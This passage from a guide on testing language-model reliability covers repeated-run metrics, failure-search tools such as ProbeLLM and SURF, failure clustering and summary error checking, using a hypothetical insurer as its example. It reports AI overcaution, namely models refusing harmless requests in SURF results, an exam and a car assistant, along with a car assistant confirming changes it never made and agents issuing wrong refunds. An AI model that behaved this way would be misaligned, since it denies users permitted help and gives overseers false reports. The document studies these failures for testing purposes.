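Other kinds of change still cause errors. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 school problems into 4,473 tests. Six kinds of change kept the answer the same, at up to five levels of severity, and a seventh made the problem unanswerable. For each kind, Golsefid recorded the collapse point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and new layouts. All four collapsed when the problem came with conflicting instructions. They usually detected when essential information was missing, but tended to calculate an answer when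 the problem was based on something impossible.

The four models were small or older ones, such as o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, so current models may do better. Both weaknesses are still worth testing for, because claim files contain the same problems. A customer may insist in a letter that the amendment doesn't apply, and a form may give the date of loss as 31 June. A correct summary would report the customer's claim as an opinion and point out that the date doesn't exist.

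### Measuring success over several runs

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* are correct. If a tester runs an item *n* times and *c* of the runs are correct, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

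Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose a model gets one item right in five of six runs:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| pass@4 | 1 − 0/15 | 1 |
| pass^4 | 5/15 | 0.33 |

There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs. All 15 include a correct run, but only five avoid the wrong one. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 0.48, which is too high because, with so few runs, this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

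The same method extends to a family of related items. For a family of four, multiplying the four values of pass^4 gives the chance that all 16 runs are correct, if the runs are independent. If the model gets one item right five times out of six and never fails on the other three, the result is

0.33 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.33

even though 23 of the 24 runs were correct. If it gets each of the four items right five times out of six, the result is 0.33⁴, or about 0.01.

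The right measure depends on the job. The insurer makes one summary per file, so its 3% limit applies to pass@1. A high pass@4 would help only if something could pick the correct summary out of the four, as a test suite sometimes can for code. A low pass^4 is a serious problem when an application does the same task many times and one mistake spoils the whole result.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this kind of reliability. They started with social media posts about models' silly mistakes, identified the skills involved, and wrote new questions that each tested a single skill. A question had to be simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries.

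They then wrote variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture. The skill tested and the difficulty stayed the same, but the correct answer could change. At least one model had to answer each variant incorrectly. This produced 315 families of questions.

Four people answered the original question in each family, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people got the question right, and another 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and similar faults. That left 136 families of four questions, or 544 questions in all.

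They ran each of the 18 models six times on every question, without tools.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try at one question (pass@1) | 97.8% | 95.6% | 91.2% | 68.7% |
| All of four tries at one question (pass^4) | 97.5% | 93.8% | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| At least one of 16 tries in a family | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
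| All 16 tries in a family | 92.4% | 80.5% | 63.0% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all 16 tries in a family, compared with 96% to 98% on a single try. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and 29.4 points on whole families, partly because Claude refused to answer some harmless questions.

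Some of this drop is expected, because a family counts as completely right only if every answer in it is right. If the top five models' errors had fallen at random across all the runs, they would have got about 60% of families completely right (0.969^16). They did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

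The errors were also unevenly spread within families. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four questions. Different models often failed on the same question. For example, 15 of the 18 got one spatial question wrong, though they rarely failed on the other three in its family. One failed claim file is therefore weak evidence that similar files will fail, so the insurer has to run those files to find out.

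The visual errors that made up 73% of wrong answers were mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for whole families from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The average gain across all 18 models on reading text in images was 5.7 points. If the insurer's errors come from misread scans, paying for more reasoning will probably not fix them.

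People found different things difficult. They did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical ones, while the models did the reverse.

The researchers kept only questions that some model had failed, which lowers the models' scores. They also kept only families where at least three of four people succeeded, so people's score of 90.8% could not have been lower than 75%. People answered only one question per family, once. Someone who gets 90.8% of questions right, with independent errors, would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time. The exam therefore doesn't show that people are more consistent than models.

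Text-only instructions give a similar result. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and made sets of ten related prompts. Under their measure, reliable@k, a model passes a set only if it succeeds on every prompt in it, each tried once, whereas pass^k repeats a single prompt. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only about 78% of the sets. Some of the related prompts changed the requirement itself, so the test was not limited to irrelevant changes. The ranking of models also changed, with Gemma 3 27B placing 17th on the original prompts and 7th on the sets.

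### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent that takes many steps can be unreliable in more ways than a model that answers one question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve measures of reliability in four groups, borrowing ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

| Group | What it measures | How they tested it |
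|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Deliberate faults, altered formats and five paraphrases of each task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher when it succeeds | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
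| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are | An LLM judge looked for violations |

Their overall score leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

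Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, although accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with tool failures and new data formats, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded.

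Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Their confidence also matched their average success rate better. On GAIA, though, their confidence was no better at separating the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, and some of the newest models were worse. This matters to the insurer if its application refers files to staff when the model is unsure. If a model is 97% confident about every file, the insurer can't use that confidence to choose which files to refer, even if the model is right about 97% of them.

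Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general, especially with only 26 tasks from one of them. Newer models may also have improved more quickly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-5.6 Sol got 54.2% of families completely right and GPT-6.2 Astra got 92.4%. That exam consists of single questions, though, and reliability on them doesn't guarantee reliability over a long task.

### Telling a systematic limit from a random error

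Consistency is not the same as correctness. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging

(2*p* − 1)²

over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The result is 0 for a task that succeeds half the time and 1 for a task that always succeeds. It is also 1 for a task that always fails. A model that reports the old excess in every run is perfectly consistent, so the insurer should never read a consistency score without the accuracy beside it.

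Consistent failure is useful to a tester, however. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail very differently. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its owner can find those tasks and deal with them, which isn't possible when it fails on different tasks each time. Testers need to run each task more than once to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

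Suppose the insurer runs each of its 100 files with amended policies five times, and a quarter of the summaries are wrong. The table shows, for two extreme cases, how many files would fail 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

| Wrong runs out of five | If the same 25 files always fail | If every file fails a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 24 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 26 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
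| 5 | 25 | 0 |

In the first case, the insurer should look for what the 25 files have in common, such as an amendment that arrived as a scan. Running the model again won't help. In the second case, only chance separates the files that failed on any one run from the 75 that passed. Taking the majority answer from five runs would cut the error rate on the excess from 25% to about 10%, at five times the cost.

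Both cases are systematic limits, because amended files will keep failing far more often than the 2% rate for other files. Repeating the runs shows whether the limit affects particular files or the whole slice.

Repetition can also identify errors that are not systematic. In the insurer's test, 8 of the 400 other files failed. The insurer can run each of these 8 files five more times and count only the new runs, since it selected the files because they had failed once. A file with a true error rate of 2% has a 90% chance of passing all five runs. But a file that fails a quarter of the time would also pass all five about 24% of the time, so five clean runs are good evidence that the original failure was random, but they don't prove it.

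If a file keeps failing, the insurer can change one detail at a time and run related files. Software can generate many such variants automatically. People testing code can similarly change a rule in the specification.

| New runs of the same file | Related files | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always fail | Nearly always fail | A systematic limit that the insurer can find and avoid |
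| Sometimes fail | Fail about as often | A systematic limit with a predictable rate |
| Nearly always fail | Pass | Something peculiar to the file, or a wrong answer key |
| Pass | Pass | A random error |

Five runs of all 500 test files would produce 2,500 summaries, far too many for experts to read. The fixed rule can check the excess stated in every summary against the policy terms, so for that figure the experts need to read only the files where the result changes between runs or is always wrong.

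## Searching for unknown failures and grouping them

Repeated runs and perturbations test an input that somebody has already chosen and close variations of it. A fixed test set can reveal an unexpected failure only if it contains an input that triggers the failure, and unusual inputs are usually missing. Automated searches use earlier results to decide what to test next. The software tries similar inputs after a failure and moves on to different kinds of input when the model keeps passing.

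### How ProbeLLM searches

Huang and colleagues built ProbeLLM on Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to decide which moves deserve more analysis. ProbeLLM applies it to test questions instead of moves:

1. The software takes questions from an existing benchmark, or from the user, and keeps some that the model fails as starting points.
2. It chooses between a broad and a local search. In a broad search, it sorts the questions tried so far by topic, and a language model writes one on a topic unlike any of them. In a local search, the language model changes a detail of an earlier question, such as a name.
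3. It picks the earlier question to build on, using a formula that favours questions with many failures and questions it has rarely tried.
4. The language model writes the new question and its reference answer, using web searches and Python programs to check facts and calculations.
5. The model under test answers, an LLM judge compares the answer with the reference, and the software updates its counts.

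The formula gives each earlier question *v* a score:

*E*(*v*) / *N*(*v*) + β √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

Here *N*(*v*) is the number of tests derived from the question, *E*(*v*) is the number of those the model failed, and *N*(*u*) is the number of tests in the whole branch. The first part is the failure rate. The second part is large for questions the search has explored little, and β sets how much weight this part gets.

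Suppose β is 0.5 and a branch has had 20 tests. Question A has led to ten tests and six failures, and question B to two tests and one failure:

A: 6/10 + 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 10) ≈ 0.87

B: 1/2 + 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 2) ≈ 1.11

The software builds on B, although A has the higher failure rate. If the model passes the new test, B's score drops to 0.84 while A's rises to 0.88, so the search returns to A. The software uses the same rule to choose between broad and local searches.

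### Turning failures into failure modes

A search like this can produce hundreds of failures, which are hard to use until someone groups them. Grouping failed questions by their wording mostly sorts them by topic. ProbeLLM therefore has GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differs from the reference, and adds that description to the question. A second model converts the combined text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A clustering program then looks for dense groups of similar embeddings and treats isolated failures as noise.

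A language model names each group based on the group's most typical failures and some from its edge. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These nearby successes show where the failure mode stops. If the insurer's model failed when an amendment was in a covering letter but succeeded when the amendment had its own page, "misreads amended policies" would be too broad a name.

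Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to run 500 tests on each of 12 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. For four of the models, they compared the failures ProbeLLM found with failures on static benchmarks. The benchmark failures fell into 2 to 6 groups and the ProbeLLM failures into 10 to 19. Few groups contained failures from both sources. The tests cost less than ten cents each on average.

However, the number of groups depends partly on how the failures are clustered. When the researchers varied the clustering settings, two failures that shared a group under at least one setting shared one under only 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the model. Between 32% and 51% of the failures also remained ungrouped, though two older search methods left 61% and 77% ungrouped.

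People found the groups fairly coherent. Five annotators saw sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another, and identified the odd one out 93% of the time. A deployer can run the same test with its own staff before naming a group.

### Starting from a described fault

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents SURF, a tool for testers who suspect a fault but don't know what triggers it. The tester describes the fault, such as "contradicts a user who is right". SURF draws up to five attributes from a long list, such as "the request is about science" or "the request restricts the form of the answer", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. Each round typically produces 360 prompts. An LLM judge scores the answers from 0 to 100 for how clearly they show the fault, and SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores.

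SURF sets each attribute's weight for the next round by adding up the scores of the kept prompts that have it. If one attribute appears in three prompts that scored 90, 80 and 70, its weight is 240. An attribute that appears only in the first has a weight of 90, so SURF will draw it less than half as often. Separate runs tend to settle on different combinations, so the researchers usually ran 15 at once.

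SURF found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It also found that Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. For each search, the table gives the percentage of the 75 final results that showed the fault.

| Fault | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini |
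|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code unnecessarily | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Analyses a problem and ignores the user's distress | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 |
| Uses mathematics where it is irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Wrongly contradicts the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 |

A figure of 100% means that the model wrongly refused every prompt in the final results. It does not measure how often the model refuses ordinary requests. Newer models have since replaced all six.

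The faults generally persisted across rewordings and repeated runs. The researchers reworded the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways, and collected 100 answers to each version. In most searches, the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than with the original wording. But it can be hard to predict which wordings will cause a failure. Haiku 4.5 rejected the sum in all 20 runs of "Does 2+5=7?" and in none of "Can 2+5=7?".

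Adding the instructions that Anthropic publishes for its own Claude applications made the faults much rarer. A deployer that finds a fault in a model on its own should therefore test for it again in the finished application.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

Murray and colleagues traced some faults to their source with a second tool, TURF. It finds training examples whose answers resemble the faulty answer and counts the features their prompts share. This requires access to a model's training data, so they used Tülu 3, whose developers have published its data.

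When a prompt used elaborate vocabulary, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code that nobody had asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in one set of coding exercises. The model had apparently learned to treat formal language as a request for code.

That evidence is correlational, but the researchers tested the cause of another fault directly. Tülu 3 would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 of its training examples correctly reject false claims of the same form, such as one that James Watt invented the airplane. The researchers trained new versions of the model with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accept true claims, and both changes made the mistake less common.

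A deployer can't repeat this with a closed model but can borrow the form of TURF's explanations, which name a trigger, a behaviour and a consequence. The insurer might write, "When an amendment changes the excess before the loss, the model reports the original excess, so the handler applies the wrong terms." Unlike "poor reasoning about policies", this description lets someone else decide whether a new file fits.

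### Searching a working application

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that find destinations and control a car's windows, lights and heating. Two of the assistants were BMW prototypes. Each test request combines content, such as the lights to turn on, with a style, such as slang, and disturbances, such as missing words. The car-control tests have nearly 1.9 billion possible combinations.

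A language model turns each combination into a request. The guided search keeps the combinations that produce the worst responses, swaps features between them and changes other features at random. Because this search tends to find the same failures repeatedly, the researchers also tried two versions that reward requests unlike the failures already found. Both replace the least useful tests, one with new tests chosen at random and the other with the new tests most distant from earlier failures.

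They compared these methods with random combinations and with a combinatorial method that systematically covers interactions between features. Each run lasted two hours. The first two columns of figures below are for BMW's navigation prototype running on GPT-5.

| Method | Failures found | Failure groups reached | Groups reached, average of all five systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | 191 | 94% | 72% |
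| Diversified search, random replacements | 137 | 99% | 77% |
| Diversified search, distant replacements | 142 | 100% | 78% |
| Combinatorial testing | 126 | 96% | 73% |
| Random testing | 123 | 95% | 78% |

Guided search found 55% more failures than random testing, but they were less varied. Variety was compared using equal numbers of failures from each method, so the comparison shows variety per failure, not the total number of groups a full run would reach. Guidance doesn't always find more failures. On BMW's car-control prototype with GPT-5, random testing found 32 failures on average, while the diversified searches found 31 and 29. A deployer should run a random test alongside a guided search to see whether the search is worth its extra complexity.

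A BMW expert with seven years' experience of conversational assistants then reviewed 20 tests from each group of car-control failures. After merging related groups, the researchers had six types of failure, listed here from most to least common:

- The assistant ignores part of a request.
- It switches a device off, or leaves it off, when the request doesn't specify on or off.
- It asks an unnecessary question.
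- It changes something that the user didn't mention.
- It confirms a change that it hasn't made.
- It refuses a harmless request, such as one to "kill the fan".

The expert considered all six realistic, though one of the published examples is debatable. A user asks the assistant to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and the assistant asks whether to set the cabin to 25°C. The researchers classify this as an unnecessary question, but the request literally means lowering the temperature by 25 degrees, so checking was sensible.

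### Grouping items by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test items mainly by which models fail them, rather than by comparing the text of the failures. If the same five models fail a science question and a programming task, they may lack an ability that both require, even though the two texts have nothing in common.

Saban collected results from 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. He grouped only the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. More than half of the individual results were missing, so he filled the gaps with each model's average. The method produced 25 groups, most of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark.

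These groups are only weakly separated. The silhouette score measures whether items are closer to their own group than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Saban's groups scored 0.12, so many tasks lie close to the border between two groups. When he shuffled each model's results 1,000 times, no shuffle scored as high as the real data. The pattern therefore isn't pure chance, but groups this blurred are only starting points for finding failure modes.

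The groups are more useful for choosing a short test. Fifty tasks spread across them ranked a new model's weaknesses more accurately than 50 random tasks, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.34. With 500 tasks, several simpler methods did better.

Some of the groups may reflect marking errors rather than weaknesses in the models. All four leading models failed 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, but only 4 of the 164 from HumanEval, a similar set. They also all failed 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, an old test of general knowledge on which leading models usually score highly. Errors in the grader or the instructions seem more likely to explain these results than real weaknesses. The 809 failed MBPP and MMLU tasks make up 65% of those that Saban grouped, and a grader that wrongly fails every model produces the kind of shared pattern that his method looks for.

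The insurer has only two or three models to compare, too few for this method. With two models, A and B, a task can fail on A alone, on B alone or on both, which gives only three groups.

### From found failures to a rate in use

A search targets inputs that make a model fail, so the resulting error rate depends on the search as well as the model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did.

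Failures collected in the past can also be a poor guide to how a new model will behave. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used these prompts to predict whether types of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a new model's release. Where the rate changed by at least half, the predicted direction was correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

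Predictions from a representative sample of conversations were right 92% of the time. The researchers took conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2, mainly because the test didn't reproduce the model's tools accurately.

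To estimate how much harm a failure mode will do, a deployer needs to know how often ordinary inputs fit the mode and how often the model fails on those inputs, but a search doesn't provide either number.

errors a year = inputs a year × share that fit the mode × failure rate on those inputs

For the insurer's amended policies, that gives the same 500 wrong summaries a year as before.

Suppose a search generates 200 artificial files with amended policies, concentrating on the most confusing cases, and the model fails on 120. Someone who treated that 60% as the failure rate in use would expect 1,200 wrong summaries a year instead of 500. The search would still be useful for showing where to look for failures.

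The mix of inputs can matter as much as the failure rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was 90% like the first set and 10% like the second could expect about 87% accuracy, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. A deployer can estimate its own mix from its records, or by labelling a random sample of inputs if the records don't identify the relevant kinds of input.

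### Confirming a suspected mode

Suppose the insurer's handlers had left amended policies off their list of slices. The insurer draws 400 files at random, and experts find 12 wrong summaries. Reviewers sort these by type of mistake. Four summaries give terms that were no longer in force, and all four come from files with an amended policy, although only 16 of the 400 files have one.

If amendments had nothing to do with the errors, the chance of finding four or more amended files among the 12 failures would be less than one in a thousand. But the reviewers could have noticed other patterns, such as long files, and each one adds to the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many slices does. With 50 unrelated properties, each as unlikely as amendments to stand out by chance, the risk that at least one would do so is about 3%.

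The largest pattern in a set of results also tends to look larger than it is. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions about linked tables and divided the results into two halves. In the first half, they found that the error rate was 67 percentage points higher on questions that required a long chain of lookups. The gap was 48 points in the second half, so the pattern was real but smaller than it first appeared.

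The insurer therefore writes down the suspected failure mode and draws its stratified sample of 100 amended files, leaving out the 16 that suggested the idea. The model summarises 25 of the 100 incorrectly, and the reviewers confirm that all 25 summaries give outdated terms. Allowing for the sample's margin of error, this suggests between 350 and 680 such summaries a year.

If most of the 25 failures involved scanned amendments, the insurer would have a narrower suspicion and would need more fresh files to test it. Small samples can easily miss such differences. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests with 80 items in each half and found that their method confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be about 36 points for the method to confirm it 80% of the time. Failing to confirm a suspected failure mode in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that it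 doesn't exist.

### Common errors in searches

As models improve, wrong reference answers account for a larger share of their apparent failures. The annotators who checked ProbeLLM's questions judged about 94% of its reference answers correct. Suppose 64 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and a strong model makes mistakes on 5% of the other 936 questions. It would appear to fail 111 times, but 64 of those failures, or 58%, would be due to wrong reference answers. An expert should check the reference answer for every apparent failure before anyone groups the failures, which takes much less time than checking every test.

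Generated inputs may also be unlike anything users send. In Sorokin and colleagues' preliminary checks, about 94% of navigation requests and 96% of car-control requests were valid. Even a valid request may be very rare. The insurer's search might produce a file with nine amendments in one week, on which the model fails every time. If no real file resembles it, the failure doesn't matter much. Claims handlers should judge whether generated files are realistic without seeing the model's summaries, because a striking failure may make a file seem more plausible than it is.

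Failures in a group can share a topic without sharing a cause. A group of failures on flood claims might include outdated terms, misread scans and invented dates, and a warning about flood claims wouldn't cover the same mistakes in fire claims. Changing one detail at a time also helps to identify causes. If the model still reports the wrong excess after the insurer replaces a scanned amendment with typed text, the scan wasn't the cause, or at least not the only one.

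The opposite mistake is to count one cause several times. Repantis and colleagues confirmed six failure patterns in their table questions, but five of them involved long chains of lookups. In several of these errors, the model stopped partway and returned an intermediate code. Reporting the five patterns as separate weaknesses would have been misleading.

Testers can also stop too early, especially after finding one dramatic failure mode. A formula called the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see, gives a rough warning. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about

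kinds seen exactly once / failures seen so far

Four of the insurer's 12 random failures are of one kind. If the other eight are all different, the estimate is 8/12, or 67%. Either the model makes many unrelated mistakes, or the insurer hasn't yet seen enough failures to recognise the next pattern. The formula assumes a random sample, so it doesn't work on failures found by deliberately searching for more of the same kind.

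A better sign that the search can stop is that new runs from different starting files no longer produce failure modes the insurer can confirm. A single run that stops finding anything new may only have exhausted the failures near its own starting files. The insurer should also keep the failures that fit no group, because two or three more like one of them could form a pattern.

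## Testing summarisation

The hypothetical insurer's handlers may never open a claim file once they have its summary, so the insurer has to find out before release which errors its application makes.

### Seven kinds of error

This short invented file concerns a burst pipe.

| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy, 1 January | Maria Hale's home insurance has an excess of £250. It excludes water damage if the home has been empty for more than 30 days. |
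| Amendment, 3 June | The excess rises to £500. |
| Claim form, 12 June | A pipe burst on 10 June. Maria Hale claims £4,200 for damage to her kitchen. |
| Plumber's report, 14 June | Corrosion probably caused the burst, but the plumber couldn't reach the pipe behind the wall. |
| Letter, 16 June | Martin Hale, Maria's brother, writes that the house had been empty since 20 April. |

If the letter is right, the house had been empty for 51 days when the pipe burst, and the insurer may owe nothing. A summary of the file could go wrong in at least seven ways.

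| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | "Maria Hale turned off the water at once." No document mentions this. |
| Contradiction | "The excess is £250." It was £500 on the day of the loss. |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the empty house. |
| Lost qualification | "Corrosion caused the burst." The plumber wrote "probably". |
| Overgeneralisation | "The pipes in the house are corroded." The plumber reported on one pipe. |
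| Wrong weight | Four sentences describe the kitchen, and half a sentence at the end mentions the empty house. |
| Merged identities | "Martin Hale claims £4,200." |

Lost qualifications and overgeneralisations are unsupported statements, but the insurer should count them separately. Reviewers easily miss them because nearly every word in them comes from the file. A summary can also give facts the wrong weight even if every statement is true and nothing is left out.

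### Why readers and overlap scores miss errors

Language models write fluently even when they get the facts wrong, and readers who give a summary a single overall score tend to mix fluency with accuracy. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) assessed the two separately in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets, which included very long documents and texts in many languages. Three people scored each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without knowing who or what had written it.

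The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and for faithfulness (whether the source supports everything a summary says). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people for coherence. Liu and colleagues think this split helps explain why earlier studies, which asked only for an overall preference, often found model summaries as good as human ones. Their own readers still ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, so fluency didn't mislead them that badly. Vendors have since released stronger models. Even so, the insurer should ask its experts about specific errors rather than whether a summary is good.

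Overlap scores such as ROUGE measure wording, not meaning, so they can be higher for the less faithful of two models. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a very small Qwen2.5 model on example summaries. It scored 0.44 on ROUGE-1 and 0.73 for faithfulness, while a model three times its size, without that training, scored 0.41 and 0.81. The training had probably taught the smaller model to imitate the wording of the examples more than their accuracy.

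### Checking a summary claim by claim

Suppose the insurer's application produces this summary:

"Maria Hale claims £4,200 for water damage to her kitchen after a pipe burst on 10 June. The excess is £250. A plumber found that corrosion caused the burst."

A reviewer can check it in five steps:

1. Split the summary into claims that could each be true or false on their own. Replace words such as "she" with names, because a merged identity can hide behind a pronoun.
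2. Search the whole file for evidence for and against each claim, and note the page. Don't stop at the first match.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted, overstated or absent from the file.
4. Compare the summary with a list of facts that it must contain.
5. Count the results.

| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Hale claims £4,200 | Claim form | Supported |
| The claim is for water damage to her kitchen | Claim form | Supported |
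| A pipe burst on 10 June | Claim form | Supported |
| The excess is £250 | Policy, but the amendment of 3 June replaced this figure | Contradicted |
| Corrosion caused the burst | Plumber's report, which says "probably" | Overstated |

A reviewer who checked the fourth claim only against the policy would mark it as supported, because the policy gives an excess of £250. For anything that can change, such as terms, addresses or amounts, the reviewer also needs to look for later documents and compare their dates with the date of the loss.

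The fourth step runs the check in reverse, from the file to the summary. A claims handler writes the list of required facts before seeing the summary, since a fluent summary can influence what seems important. For this file the list might be the amount claimed, the date of the loss, the excess in force on that date, and the evidence that the house was empty. The two checks give two scores:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the summary = 3/5 = 60%

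coverage = required facts in the summary / all required facts = 2/4 = 50%

Now suppose the application corrects the excess to £500 and adds "probably". The file supports all five claims, so faithfulness rises to 100%, but coverage rises only to 75% because the summary still doesn't mention the empty house. A handler who relied on it could pay £3,700 on a claim that the policy excludes, whereas the wrong excess would have cost the insurer only £250. Both versions of the summary count as wrong under the insurer's definition of an error.

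Neither score measures whether the summary gives each fact the right emphasis. To test for that, the insurer can have one handler decide the claim from the summary alone and another decide it from the file. If they disagree, and the summary contains every required fact and no false ones, its emphasis may be at fault. The handlers may also have different opinions about the claim, so the insurer needs to know how often two handlers disagree when both read the file.

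The insurer must also decide whether true information from outside the file counts as an error. Liu and colleagues found that, on one dataset of science articles rewritten for the public, human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence. Their scores rose when outside evidence also counted, because the writers had added accurate explanations. The stricter rule is better for a claim file because a handler needs to know what the file supports, and could mistake a true statement about how pipes usually corrode for a finding about the pipe in the claim.

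### How often models make these errors

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) found that unsupported claims were the main fault in language models' summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised the records of 200 trials for three audiences: healthcare providers, patients, and the organisations that pay for treatment. This produced 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. One annotator scored 51 of them on six scales, from 1 for a clear fault to 3 for none. The average score was 1.55 for unsupported claims, 2.29 for factual accuracy, and about 2.7 each for selective reporting and the handling of statistics.

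The fault occurred even though the models had instructions to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data, so such instructions don't reliably prevent it. But one annotator's marks on 51 summaries are not enough to estimate how often it would occur in use.

Williams cites a larger study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from medical summaries. They found hallucinations, meaning statements unfaithful to the source, in 1.47% of the sentences, and classified 44% of the hallucinations as major. At that rate, if errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence summary would have a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination and a 12% chance of containing a major one.

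Overgeneralisation is subtler. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- A result about a defined group becomes a statement about a whole category.
- A result in the past tense becomes a general truth in the present tense.
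- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

In one case, researchers reported that two particular doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for these patients and left out the doses and the 26-week period.

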